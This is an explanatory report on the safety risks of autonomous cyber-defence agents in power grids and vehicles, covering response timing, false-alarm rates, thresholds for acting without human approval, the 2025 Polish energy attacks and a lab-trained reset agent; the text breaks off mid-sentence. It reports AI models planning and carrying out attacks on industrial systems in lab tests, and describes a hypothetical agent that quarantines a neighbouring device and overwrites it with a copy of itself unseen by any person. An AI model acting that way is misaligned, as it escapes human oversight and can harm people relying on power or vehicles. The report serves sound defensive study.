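# Safety risks of autonomous cyber-defence agents in power grids and vehicles

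## What an autonomous cyber-defence agent is and what it can touch

An autonomous cyber-defence agent is software that detects a cyber intrusion, chooses a response and carries it out without waiting for human approval. The best-known design comes from military research, and the same idea now appears in work on electricity networks and road vehicles. Both depend on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. A wrong response on an office network may interrupt people's work for a morning, but on OT it can cut off a town's electricity or a car's power in traffic. A response that comes too late can have the same effects, because by then the attacker can control the same equipment.

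*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) describes a realistic hypothetical case in a substation, a site where power lines meet and switchgear connects or disconnects them. An agent there detects what look like malicious commands to the protective relays, the devices that measure current, voltage or frequency and open a circuit breaker when they detect a fault. Within milliseconds, the agent isolates part of the network, reroutes control traffic and blocks outside sources. If the commands were hostile, waiting could have let the attacker open breakers and black out everyone downstream. But if they came from an engineer doing maintenance, the alarm was a false positive, meaning harmless activity triggered it, and the agent has needlessly cut the control room off from a working substation.

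*REACT* (Hamad, Finkenzeller and colleagues, 2024) describes an intrusion-response system for vehicles. In one test case, an attacker feeds manipulated images to the front camera of a car travelling at 70 km/h in the countryside, which changes how the car accelerates. The system's proposed responses included restarting the camera and restarting the acceleration control. If the agent does nothing, the car keeps speeding up or slowing down based on false information, but if it restarts the acceleration control, nothing governs the car's speed properly until the restart finishes. *ATHENA* (2025), a paper on detecting intrusions in vehicles, recounts a remote attack on a real car, in which the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee, after which Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

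### The AICA design

The fullest blueprint for such software is the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent, or AICA. Scientists from 11 countries drew it up in a NATO research group between 2016 and 2019, according to *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (2019), and the US Army's research laboratory published it. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, Kott, Théron and colleagues (2018) assume that the agent is defending a single vehicle, vessel or drone with malware already on board and an enemy jamming its radio link. They also assume that nobody on board has the skill or time to fight the malware, and that nobody elsewhere can reach the platform. Much of the case for autonomy rests on these assumptions. They fit a driverless car with a poor connection fairly well, but they fit a substation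 with a wired link to a staffed control room much less well, so the case for autonomy there has to rest on speed.

*Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (Kott, 2023) sets out five functions for such an agent: sensing, planning, collaboration, execution and learning. *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, 2019) gives an imaginary timeline in which an agent performs most of these functions in 28 seconds. The timings only illustrate the order of events.

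Sensing means collecting network traffic, logs and device states and comparing them with known patterns. In the timeline, an agent on a military device detects suspicious activity after 0.2 seconds. A match with a problem pattern triggers planning. One component proposes courses of action from a stock of responses, and another chooses among them, removes steps that do not fit and adds precautions. When there is too little time to plan, the agent falls back on simple "if this condition, then that action" rules. Collaboration means consulting other agents or a command centre. The agent in the timeline queries its command centre almost at once, gets no reply, queries two neighbouring agents at 3 seconds and stops waiting at 10 seconds.

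Execution follows at 12 seconds. The agent diverts the malware into a honeypot, a decoy system where it can do no damage, because it has low confidence in its detection. In the AICA design, execution also includes checking that each step ran and had the intended effect. In the learning stage, the agent then compares the result with the goal and updates its knowledge. At 23 seconds, a late reply arrives from one neighbour with an invalid signature. The agent concludes that malware has taken over the neighbour, quarantines it and overwrites it with a copy of itself. One uncertain detection has led the agent to replace the software on a second device in under half a minute, without any person seeing any of these steps.

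De Lucia and his co-authors call this agent fully autonomous. A semi-autonomous version would hand low-confidence cases to a human analyst and wait. The AICA requirements provide for a human controller who can observe, direct and modify the agent when circumstances permit. This is one form of human override, a person's power to stop, change or reverse what the agent does. Kott doubts that people can usefully intervene at machine speed and would rather they set the agent's goals and limits beforehand.

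Kott and colleagues assign the detection of abnormal physical behaviour to other monitoring systems, not to the agent. This matters for grids and cars because the agent is meant to keep the machine behaving correctly by protecting its computers, but may have no measurements of how the machine is behaving. Kott and colleagues also concede that the agent's actions may "break" the computer it protects, and they weigh that risk against the death and destruction an enemy could cause. Kott applies the same balance outside the battlefield, and describes AICA as "essentially a robot that, by necessity, must be given a chain saw". The balance is harder to strike in civilian life because on most days no enemy is present, and a false positive then harms people who were in no danger.

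### Playbooks, planners and learned agents

Much security software already acts by itself, following a playbook, a fixed list of steps for each type of alarm. Yazdinejad and colleagues call defence agentic only if the software weighs the context and selects among several permitted responses, which excludes software that just follows a playbook. They regard fully agentic systems as still largely conceptual or at an early stage. *COHORT* (2026), a paper on hardening networks by replaying attacks against them, uses a broader definition that includes scripted programs as the simplest kind of defence agent.

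The disagreement matters more for checking what a system will do than for the physical harm it can cause. A blocked command has the same effect on a breaker whether a script or a learned model blocked it, so experience with fixed automation is relevant to newer agents. But an engineer can read a playbook to see every action that may follow a given alarm, while for an agent that chooses its actions, the engineer can list the permitted actions but cannot be sure which one it will take or when.

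Agents that choose their actions use different methods. A planning agent uses a model of the network to work out a sequence of actions that leads to its goal. A reinforcement-learning agent tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for good results and gradually learns a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. *COHORT* describes these agents as opaque and hard to move from one environment to another. The difficulty of moving them is a serious drawback in power grids, because no two substations have quite the same layout. An agent built on a large language model has general knowledge from its training text and can propose, criticise and explain actions in words. One such system turns intrusion alerts into firewall rules, and some designs combine a language model with reinforcement learning. A written explanation helps an engineer review a decision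 afterwards, but the decision may still be wrong.

An agent can also choose its actions without machine learning. Hamad and colleagues used weighted scores and linear programming, a standard method for finding the best option under constraints. They rejected learned models for cars because of their memory and computing demands and uncertain outputs. Most vehicle work is even simpler. According to *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it tends to study detection separately from control, or to offer only a few predefined responses.

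### How a distribution grid is controlled

The transmission grid carries electricity over long distances at high voltage. The distribution grid carries it from substations to streets and buildings at lower voltage. Operators run the distribution grid from a control room through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system they use to monitor and control remote equipment.

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the chain from control server to circuit breaker. The server polls field sites by radio, telephone line, fibre or satellite at set intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds. At the site, a remote terminal unit gathers measurements and passes on commands. Protective relays may report through this unit or directly to the server. The circuit breaker, at the end of the chain, physically opens or closes the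 circuit.

Relays usually have their own programming and can trip a breaker without instructions from the control room, because a short circuit can wreck equipment long before the control room next polls the relay. If an agent cuts the SCADA link, this fast local protection keeps running, but operators can no longer monitor the equipment or switch it remotely. Losing monitoring and control can still cause a wide blackout. In NIST's example, a microwave network fails, a large generating unit goes offline, a transmission substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads until the outage reaches water treatment and gas production.

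Inside the substation, relays and controllers also exchange messages, often in a format called GOOSE. *QUIC-TRIP* (2026), a paper on securing this traffic, explains that GOOSE's designers put availability and low delay ahead of confidentiality and integrity, and left out cryptographic protection. An agent watching the traffic therefore has no signature to check and must judge from context whether an order to open a breaker is genuine. If it judges wrongly, it may discard a message that would have cleared a real fault.

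Yazdinejad and colleagues report that current practice confines automated responses to the network and forbids changes to relay logic or physical switching without human authorisation. Even within these limits, an agent can stop a breaker from opening, because trip messages and operators' commands reach the breakers over the network.

### How a vehicle is controlled

A modern car runs on many small computers called electronic control units (ECUs). Manufacturers group them by function, such as entertainment, driver assistance or powertrain, and connect the groups through gateways. An attacker can enter through a weakly protected unit, typically the entertainment system, and move from there to a more critical one.

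Many of these units exchange messages over a shared network, the CAN bus. Newer cars add faster networks, but many safety-critical functions still depend on CAN, according to *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (2026). Every CAN message starts with an identifier, and when two units transmit at once, the message with the lower identifier goes first. An attacker who controls one unit can exploit this by sending about 8,000 messages a second with the lowest possible identifier, which crowds out all other messages, according to the survey *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network* (2025). Another attack causes transmission errors until the target unit stops transmitting, and the unit stays offline until something reactivates it. The identifier describes a message's content and not its sender, so a receiving unit cannot tell a forged speed reading from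 a real one.

An agent in the central gateway can monitor the whole car, but Hamad and colleagues note that it is then a single point of failure. Putting an agent in every unit avoids this but needs computing power that small units may lack.

An automated car also has an automated driving system, which turns camera, radar and other sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels. At level 0 the driver does everything, perhaps with warnings or momentary help. Level 1 assists with steering or speed, and level 2 assists with both while the driver supervises throughout. At level 3 the system drives under certain conditions, and a person must take over on request. At level 4 it drives without human fallback within a defined range of roads, weather and speeds, called its operational design domain. Level 5 has no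 such limits. *SecODD* (2026) proposes applying the idea of a bounded domain to cyber-defence agents, on the grounds that the hard problem arises when an automated response may cross a "service-critical boundary".

### What the usual responses do to equipment

An intrusion response is any action taken against a detected intrusion. Hamad and colleagues list 33 for vehicles, from extra logging and "no action" to isolation, restarts and a safe mode. Many are harmless, but the table covers five common ones that can affect the physical equipment.

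| Response | In a distribution grid | In a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Block traffic | Stops hostile commands, and possibly an operator's command or a relay's trip message | Stops forged messages, and possibly genuine ones that braking or steering needs |
| Isolate a device or network segment | Contains the intruder; the control room may lose sight of the substation | Contains the intruder; other units lose the isolated unit's data |
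| Restart a device | A restarting relay cannot trip; slower backup protection may then disconnect a wider area | The function disappears until the restart ends |
| Revoke credentials | Shuts out a password thief, and possibly the engineer who must restore supply | Shuts out false diagnostic or update tools, and possibly genuine remote support |
| Reconfigure | Wrong relay settings cause misoperation: a trip without a fault, or a fault without a trip | Changed limits or a switch to safe mode can slow the car or drop driver assistance |

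Some of these responses have the same physical effect as an attack. *ATHENA* describes a "suspension attack", in which an intruder stops a control unit from sending messages. An agent that isolates the unit also stops its messages from reaching the rest of the car. An attacker may therefore try to cause damage by triggering the agent's response. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* examines how small alterations to valid messages can make a detector classify harmless traffic as hostile, and warns that false alarms can trigger unnecessary countermeasures.

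How should an agent weigh a response against the intrusion? Hamad and colleagues put the comparison into numbers. They score the impact of an intrusion as

$$I = w_S S + w_F F + w_O O + w_P P + w_E E$$

where the capital letters on the right stand for safety, financial, operational and privacy harm and for the driving environment. Each takes the value 0, 1, 10 or 100, and each $w$ is an adjustable weight. The cost of a response is

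$$c = w_A A + w_{Perf} Perf$$

which counts the loss of availability and of performance. Their linear-programming selector permits a response only if $c < I$. In the prototype, $E$ depends on speed alone: 0 below 30 km/h, 1 from 30, 10 from 50 and 100 from 75.

At higher speeds, the formula therefore rates the attack as more serious but the response as no more harmful. As a result, the rule can forbid restarting a control unit in a car park but allow it on a motorway, where losing that unit is far more dangerous. The system lets designers attach preconditions to a response, and they could add a speed limit to prevent this.

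### Why a grid and a car have different safe states

A safe state is one in which a system can remain without unacceptable danger. Equipment is fail-safe if it enters a safe state when something fails, as an industrial press does by stopping. It is fail-operational if it keeps a vital function running after the failure, perhaps in reduced form.

Relays switch off a damaged power line to make it safe, but cutting power is rarely safe for the grid as a whole. Hospitals, water pumps and medical equipment in homes need electricity, and a sudden loss of load or generation in one place can upset the balance between supply and demand elsewhere. NIST therefore recommends reducing automation in stages, from full automation to emergency operation with more human involvement, and then to manual operation.

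Abroshan and Barrere (2026), in *Stability-aware evaluation of Zero Trust enforcement semantics*, modelled a microgrid, a small local power network, in which an authorisation service had to approve each control command. They studied access control, not a cyber-defence agent, and compared two rules for what the controller could do when the service went down. Under a "fail-closed" rule it lost all authority, while under the alternative it kept limited authority to correct the frequency. In the worst combination of outage and delay, failing closed made the peak frequency deviation up to 66.8% larger. Delay explained only part of this increase. The rest came from removing the feedback that had been holding the frequency steady. A cyber-defence agent would also remove that feedback if it isolated a controller or revoked its credentials. The 66.8% figure comes from the worst case in one model and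 is little guide to how often such a combination would occur in practice.

A car has a safe state, but at speed it needs time and working controls to reach it. Cutting all power at 110 km/h leaves the car moving in traffic, possibly without steering assistance. Steering and braking therefore have to be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a fault, at least until the car has stopped. When an automated vehicle cannot continue its trip, it is designed to reach a stable, stopped state that engineers call the minimal risk condition. A hard shoulder is a good place to stop, a live traffic lane is worse, and a railway crossing is worse still.

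Who brings the car to a safe stop depends on its level of automation. At level 2, an attentive driver can take the wheel if an agent shuts down the assistance system. At level 4 there may be no driver, and the automated driving system has to find a place to stop. If an agent isolates that system's computer because it may be infected with malware, the car can no longer pull over unless the manufacturer has fitted a separate backup that the same malware cannot reach.

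## Calculations of how fast a defence must act and how sure it must be

Designers who let an agent take steps like these without asking anyone usually give speed as the reason. The argument treats an intrusion as a race. Let $T_{harm}$ be the time between the first sign of an intrusion that the defence could notice and the moment something physical goes wrong. The defence wins if

$$T_{detect} + T_{decide} + T_{act} < T_{harm}$$

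Autonomy mainly shortens $T_{decide}$, the time a person would otherwise take to read the alarm, call a colleague and approve a response. Removing the person changes the outcome only when the harm would occur after the agent's response but before a human one. If detection takes a week, saving fifteen minutes on the decision hardly matters. If the harm is a few milliseconds away, a person cannot respond in time, and the agent may not either.

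An agent that acts earlier also has less evidence to act on. Any estimate of how fast it must act therefore needs to come with an estimate of how often it will be wrong and how much harm its mistakes will cause.

### The millisecond claim

Yazdinejad and colleagues describe a "governance latency gap", which arises when safe operation requires action faster than human judgment, authorisation or accountability procedures allow. In their example, a smart grid may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent cascading failures, while regulatory procedures take minutes or longer. They argue that existing rules rest on four assumptions that fail at such speeds: that an identifiable person makes the decision, that escalation means telling people before acting, that others can follow the reasoning as it happens, and that the effects stay within one territory.

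In the paper's substation scenario, the agent acts on what it classes as a high-confidence threat without an operator's approval. If an outage follows, designers, vendors and operators share responsibility, and investigators have to work out the agent's reasons from logs. This argument is sound, even if the agent takes ten seconds to act. The millisecond figure matters for whether there was time to ask a person, but the paper gives no source or calculation for it.

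Electrical protection times are normally measured in milliseconds. IEC 61850, the international standard for substation communication, allows about 3 milliseconds for the most urgent trip messages to pass from one device to another. A modern relay on a high-voltage line typically detects a short circuit within one or two cycles of the current, which is 20 to 40 milliseconds at 50 Hz, and the breaker needs a few more cycles to interrupt the current.

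Unlike a short circuit, an intruder's login damages nothing by itself. The harm begins when the intruder sends a command such as an order to open a breaker, which then opens within a fraction of a second. An agent that first notices the attack at that point has only milliseconds to act. It can stop the command only if it holds messages for inspection before passing them on, which also delays every genuine trip message. An agent that watches a copy of the traffic will usually be too late. It can still cut the substation's network link to prevent further commands, but this does not close the breaker or stop a cascade that is already spreading through overloaded lines and tripping relays. A deadline of milliseconds is therefore reasonable for blocking one hostile command, but not for isolating a substation.

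Short deadlines are easier to justify for cars. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism intervenes. Detection and reaction must both finish within this interval, which varies with the function, the speed and the surroundings.

A rough calculation shows the range. Take a car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, with 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If a forged steering command pushes it sideways at 3 m/s², it crosses the line after

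$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.85}{3}} \approx 0.75 \text{ seconds}$$

If a forged command instead makes the car accelerate at the same rate, and a vehicle 30 metres ahead keeps to the car's original speed, the two collide after about 4.5 seconds. A driver who is paying attention may brake in time in this second case, but in the first nobody has time to read and approve a proposed intrusion response. Engineers developed the interval for malfunctions, though, and an attacker can wait until a bend or an oncoming lorry makes it shortest.

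A simple limiter that caps steering torque can meet a deadline of under a second without determining whether the cause was an attack or a broken sensor, much as a relay clears a short circuit whatever caused it. Such a deadline therefore does not show that a car needs a cyber-defence agent.

### How long intrusions have taken

A recent attack on real power plants unfolded over days. On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company and two combined heat and power plants. *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), by Poland's national computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, reconstructs the attack on the smaller of the two combined heat and power plants, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people.

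The intruder entered through a wind farm's firewall and reached the plant over a private mobile network that the distribution operator used for its remote equipment. The intruder began scanning that network on 18 December, tried and failed to log in to the plant's own firewall, and failed again three days later. On 21 December the intruder scanned the plant's internal network, and on 25 December connected to three industrial controllers. The intruder resumed activity at about 5:30 a.m. on 29 December, and at about 7:00 stopped the controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Staff began recovery at about 7:30, but the intruder remained in the network until about 10:10. No customer lost heat or electricity.

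The defenders thus had 11 days from the first scan, or about 90 minutes from the intruder's return on the last morning. Staff at the plant did not recognise the attack even after the turbine stopped, because contractors were doing maintenance that day and the company assumed that the contractors' engineers had made a mistake. Slow approval therefore did not let the attack through, and an agent that made the same assumption would not have stopped it even if it could decide within a millisecond.

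The larger plant, which heats nearly half a million customers, is better evidence for automation. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), the attacker launched a wiper, a program that destroys data, across the company's computers. Antivirus software missed it, but a second security tool stopped it on more than 100 machines where it was already running. That tool had planted decoy files that raise an alarm when a program starts to alter them. The attacker tried a modified version the same day, and it also failed. No human team could have stopped the program on 100 computers in that time. But the tool followed a fixed rule on ordinary computers, where halting one suspicious program does little harm, so its success is weaker evidence for an agent that can isolate a turbine controller.

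The same plant also shows how much time people can waste. Suspicious activity began there between March and May 2025, and the security tool detected a probable attempt to steal passwords. In July an intruder copied the whole database of user accounts. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same attacker came back in December. If it was, a person who took a day or two after the password alarm to expel the intruder would still have acted months before the December return.

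The attack on the Polish wind and solar farms had a long warning period but a quick final phase. The attacker changed settings on some control computers on 8 December and scanned some of the sites on 25 December. On the day of the attack, partly automated tools went through the devices in order of network address and loaded corrupted software onto remote terminal units, which then restarted endlessly. The distribution operators lost remote control, though the farms kept generating. In two cases the attacker disabled protective relays. The 2015 blackout in Ukraine also followed a long preparation, in which intruders spent months inside the power companies' networks.

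AI may shorten that preparation. In October 2026 Booz Allen, an American consulting and defence contractor, published a test of AI models in an isolated industrial laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective across eight scenarios, adapted when something blocked them, and went from a compromised network perimeter to an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They also moved a robot arm within minutes, according to *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026).

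Sixteen minutes is far longer than a few milliseconds, but a control room might need about that long to find the right person and get an answer. The test therefore supports autonomy better than the millisecond claim does. The figure covers only the time to reach a control network, and an attacker may need longer to work out how to do damage there. In a separate test by the security company Frenos, ten AI models had to plan attacks on industrial systems from information about the target. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of them produced a working plan in roughly 90% of attempts, while three others that the researchers also counted as frontier models did so in between 17.9% and 31.9%. Frenos tested only planning, so the result is relevant to how many attackers could try such an attack but doesn't measure how quickly they could cause harm.

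Medairy and Turner (2026) go further in *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight*, an article in Booz Allen's magazine, and write that "attacks now unfold in minutes, not days". However, Booz Allen sells cyber defence, and the Polish attacks took days or months. Laboratory results show what a fast attacker can do, but not how many real attackers work that fast.

| Event | Time | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
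| An urgent trip message crosses a substation network | about 3 milliseconds | Communication standard |
| A relay recognises a short circuit | about 20–40 milliseconds | Typical engineering value |
| A forged steering command pushes a car out of its lane | about 0.75 seconds | Calculation above |
| AI agents get from the perimeter to a control network | just over 16 minutes | Laboratory test (Townsend) |
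| The intruder returns to the smaller Polish plant and stops its controllers | about 90 minutes | Field record (CERT Polska) |
| The first scan leads to the stopped turbine | 11 days | Field record (CERT Polska) |
| The first suspicious activity at the larger plant leads to the wiper | at least 7 months, possibly with two intruders | Field record (CERT Polska) |

### Why most alarms are false

In most of these cases a defence had time to act but first had to recognise the attack, which is hard because attacks are rare compared with ordinary traffic.

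Suppose a utility's network carries 10,000 sessions a day, a session being one connection between two machines. One session in a million is malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious sessions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. These are invented numbers, and 0.1% would be a respectable rate. The network then sees one malicious session every 100 days, but about ten false alarms every day. With $b$ for the share of sessions that are malicious, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

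$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{db}{db + f(1-b)} = \frac{0.99 \times 10^{-6}}{0.99 \times 10^{-6} + 0.001 \times 0.999999} \approx 0.001$$

About one alarm in 1,000 is real. Even a detector that caught every attack would still produce about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. Lowering the false-alarm rate to one in 100,000 harmless sessions would raise the share of real alarms to about one in 11.

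Requiring a second detector to confirm each alarm can help as much. If both detectors have the original error rates and their errors are independent, about half of the confirmed alarms are real. Independence is hard to achieve, though. An engineer who connects from an unfamiliar laptop at night to repair a relay may look suspicious to both detectors for the same reason.

The base rate can also change quickly. If an attack campaign made one session in 1,000 malicious, about half of the original detector's alarms would be correct. CERT Polska applied the same reasoning to the smaller plant, where the company had blamed the contractor for its stopped turbine and reported the stoppage for information only. Because CERT Polska knew of similar events elsewhere, it treated the stoppage as a possible attack, and it was right. An agent with access only to its own site's traffic would not know about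 those other events.

This affects what "high confidence" means in the substation scenario. A detector may give a session an anomaly score of 0.99, but that score is the probability of an attack only if somebody has calibrated it against how often attacks occur. Without that calibration, an agent can be 99% confident by its own measure that each session it flags is an attack, and be wrong about 999 in every 1,000 of them.

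### When acting alone beats asking a person

This calculation gives how likely an attack must be before the agent should act without asking a person. Let $p$ be the probability that the alarm is real, $\lambda$ the loss a real attack causes per minute, $\tau$ the minutes a person takes to answer, and $C$ the loss caused by acting when there is no attack. All losses are measured in the same unit, which could be money or customer-minutes without supply. Assume for now that the person always answers correctly, that the response always works, and that responding to a real attack causes the same loss $R$ whether the agent or the person orders it.

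If the agent acts at once, the expected cost is $pR + (1-p)C$. If it asks first, the expected cost is $p(R + \lambda\tau)$, because a real attack continues for $\tau$ minutes and a false alarm costs nothing. $R$ cancels, and the agent should act alone if

$$p\lambda\tau > (1-p)C \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{C}{C + \lambda\tau}$$

With $C = 100$ and $\lambda = 10$ a minute, a person who takes 15 minutes gives a threshold of $100/250 = 0.4$. If the person answers within one minute, the threshold rises to $100/110$, or about 0.91. A utility that keeps a qualified analyst on shift therefore has much less reason to let the agent act alone. The cost of a needless action matters just as much, as the thresholds for $\lambda = 10$ show:

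| Cost of a needless action | Person answers in 1 minute | In 15 minutes | In 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.63 |

The detector in the base-rate example gives $p \approx 0.001$, far below nearly every threshold in the table. At a 15-minute delay, such an alarm justifies the agent acting alone only if a needless action does less than about 0.15 in harm, which is the harm a real attack does in one second. Extra logging might pass that test, but isolating a substation would not. An agent that responded to every alarm with an action whose harm is 100 would do about 100,000 in harm for each real attack it caught, and would prevent 150 by not waiting for a person. The detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 670,000 harmless sessions to reach the threshold of 0.4,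 and to about one in ten million to reach 0.91.

The steady damage rate $\lambda$ is the least realistic part of the model. In Poland the intruder did no physical damage to the smaller plant for 11 days and then stopped a turbine within minutes. For an attack like that, $H \times F(\tau)$ should replace $\lambda\tau$, where $H$ is the total harm and $F(\tau)$ is the chance that it happens before the person answers. With $H = 1{,}000$, $C = 100$ and a 15-minute delay, $F$ is about 0.001 if the harm is equally likely to come at any minute of an 11-day intrusion, and the agent should ask unless $p$ exceeds 0.99. If the whole intrusion takes only 16 minutes, $F$ is about 0.94 and the agent should act alone once $p$ exceeds 0.10. Much of the disagreement about autonomy is over which of these attackers a utility expects, and the two may look alike early in an intrusion.

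It also matters whether someone can undo the action. The model treats $C$ as fixed, but the cost of wrongly blocking a remote connection grows until a person notices the false alarm and lifts the block. If a needless action costs $c$ a minute until it is reversed, both sides of the inequality are proportional to $\tau$, so the delay cancels out and the rule becomes $p > c/(c+\lambda)$. At $c = 1$ and $\lambda = 10$, the threshold is 0.09 however long the person takes. This favours letting an agent take mild, reversible steps while it waits for an answer. The same reasoning does not apply to a tripped turbine or a car stopped in a live lane, where much of the harm comes at the start.

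Dropping the other assumptions can raise or lower the threshold. If the person wrongly approves the response to a fifth of false alarms, asking saves only four-fifths of $C$, and the 15-minute threshold falls from 0.40 to 0.35. It falls further if the person also dismisses some real attacks. If the response works only half the time, regardless of who orders it, acting early saves half as much and the threshold rises to 0.57. A response can also do more harm during a real attack than when there is no attack, for example by cutting off the operators who are trying to recover.

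The omission that is hardest to repair is that the model treats false alarms as accidents, although an attacker may trigger the agent's response on purpose. In that case $p$ is high because an attack is under way, but acting is still a mistake.

### Building the threshold into an agent

An operator who wants an agent to follow the inequality must estimate $C$ and $\lambda$ for each action and site in advance. Yazdinejad and colleagues offer four principles. Operators should declare an "autonomy envelope" that lists the actions the agent may take and the equipment, including relays, that it may not alter except under emergency authority. The envelope should also set time limits that only a person can extend and a fallback for when sensing fails. Thresholds should determine when the agent must turn to a person. Protected logs should let outside auditors trace every action back to the policy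 that allowed it. Neighbouring operators should agree on how to warn one another, because isolation in one grid can disturb another across a border.

Under their escalation rule, the agent must ask for authorisation or switch to a mode with less authority if it has acted for too long, if its confidence is too low, or if the estimated risk or the effect on outsiders is too high. They do not propose values for these limits. A single limit on confidence would probably work badly, because the right value in the table of thresholds runs from below 0.01 to 0.99 depending on the action and on who is on duty. The rule also sends the most dangerous decisions to people, who are too slow according to the latency argument above. Their solution is the mode with less authority, which the arithmetic of reversible actions supports if the agent can take a step that holds the attacker back and causes little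 disruption.

Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021) describe the dilemma more generally in *Autonomous Cyber Defense Introduces Risk*. They argue that manual defences may be unable to respond in real time at the scale an attack requires, and that by the time people detect and repair a breach, the damage is done. They conclude that autonomous defence becomes essential where human response is impractical, but that it brings its own risk of unintended functional, safety, security or ethical harm. Both $\lambda\tau$ and $C$ in the inequality therefore matter in their account. To manage the risk, they look at how designers train and constrain the agent and what feedback its algorithm receives.

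In the base-rate example, training is difficult because a site with one malicious session every 100 days supplies fewer than four real examples a year. Attackers and ordinary users also change their habits in the meantime, so a false-alarm rate measured at installation may not last. Feedback can teach a reinforcement-learning agent to avoid needless actions if its reward includes a penalty for them. Someone must set that penalty, which requires assigning a value to $C$.

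An engineer can set a constraint without attack data, for example by forbidding the agent to disconnect a hospital's supply whatever its estimate of $p$. This is equivalent to making $C$ infinite for that action. But an attacker who learns of the rule can work through the hospital's connection, knowing that the agent will not cut it.

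## Laboratory tests of defence agents in power and industrial networks

In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) of KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, trained an agent to defend a small industrial plant, penalising needless actions, and then tested it against real attack tools. The plant was an emulation. Its controllers, operator screens and network ran as working software on a computer, and programs stood in for its two water tanks. An emulation is closer to reality than a simulation, which only calculates what a model predicts, but it has no physical equipment that could overflow or burn out.

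### An agent that resets machines

The office network of the emulated plant connects to two operator screens and an engineering workstation. These three supervisory machines command two programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run the tanks. The attacker starts inside the office network and has to scan the supervisory machines, break into one, study how it controls the tanks and then tamper with a tank.

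The agent observes the system only through six counts of packets (small units of network traffic), which it receives every 30 seconds. One count covers all traffic between the parts of the network. Three cover traffic between the office network and each supervisory machine, and two cover traffic between the supervisory machines and each controller. The agent does not receive packet contents or tank levels. Ordinary work also produces packets, so a high count can come from either an intruder or an engineer.

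After each set of counts, the agent picks one of seven actions: wait, reset one of the three machines, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything. A reset reboots the target and gives it new credentials and a new network address. This removes the intruder but can interrupt the process.

To learn how packet counts relate to attacks, Le and Stadler ran the plant for 40,000 periods of 30 seconds, about 14 days. Measuring how the counts depend on the state of the plant and the agent's last action would mean covering 52,500 combinations. They estimate that this would take about 100 million measurements, or about 95 years at 30 seconds each. They therefore assumed that the counts depend only on what the attacker is doing at the time. Under this assumption, the agent cannot tell an attacker's traffic from the traffic caused by machines restarting and reconnecting after a reset.

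The study's best agent uses a particle filter, a method for tracking something that cannot be observed directly. The filter holds 500 guesses about the complete state of the plant. In each period, it moves every guess one step forward using a model of what the attacker does next, then favours the guesses that fit the new packet counts. If the first tank is corrupted in 150 of the 500 guesses, the agent assigns a 30% probability to that corruption. A neural network, trained on simulated attacks for about an hour on a laptop processor, uses these probabilities to choose an action.

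Le and Stadler tested the filter agent in the emulated plant against three attackers. An opportunistic attacker took the shortest route to a tank, an explorative one mapped the plant first, and an adaptive one avoided machines that the agent had just reset. Each attacker played 20 episodes of 50 minutes. The filter agent accumulated a lower total penalty than two versions without a filter, one that saw only the latest set of packet counts and one that saw the latest four sets. It performed almost as well as an idealised agent that could see everything the attacker did. In simulation, it also did better than a simple rule that resets a component once the expected damage passes a threshold. As Le and Stadler expected, its penalty was higher in the emulation than in the simulation because it had trained on a simplified model.

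The version that saw four sets of counts tended to do worse than the one that saw a single set, so a longer memory alone did not help. Much of the filter's advantage therefore probably comes from its model of the attacker. This reliance is a weakness outside the laboratory, because the three test attackers followed strategies that the agent had trained against. Le and Stadler did not study how the agent performs against other attackers or in another plant. In their model, every action also takes effect immediately, so a reset tank is back to normal by the next period. They leave a trial on an industrial testbed to future work, along with operational safety, so nothing in the design stops the agent from resetting a tank at a dangerous moment.

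Every episode also included an attacker. The three series total about 50 hours of operation under attack, whereas the utility in the base-rate example went 100 days between malicious sessions. The test therefore gives no estimate of how often the agent would reset a healthy plant during a month without attacks.

### What the cost table implies

The agent trained on these costs:

| Condition or action | Cost |
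|---|---|
| A tank process is corrupted | 10 per period |
| The intruder has scanned a supervisory machine | 0.2 per period |
| The intruder has broken into it | 1.5 per period |
| The intruder has studied how it controls the tanks | 3.5 per period |
| Reset one supervisory machine | 2 |
| Reset one tank process | 3 |
| Reset everything | 12 |

The simple threshold rule multiplies the belief in each condition by its cost and resets when the result is high enough. Le and Stadler derive the thresholds from the reset costs. If the two are equal, the rule resets a tank process once

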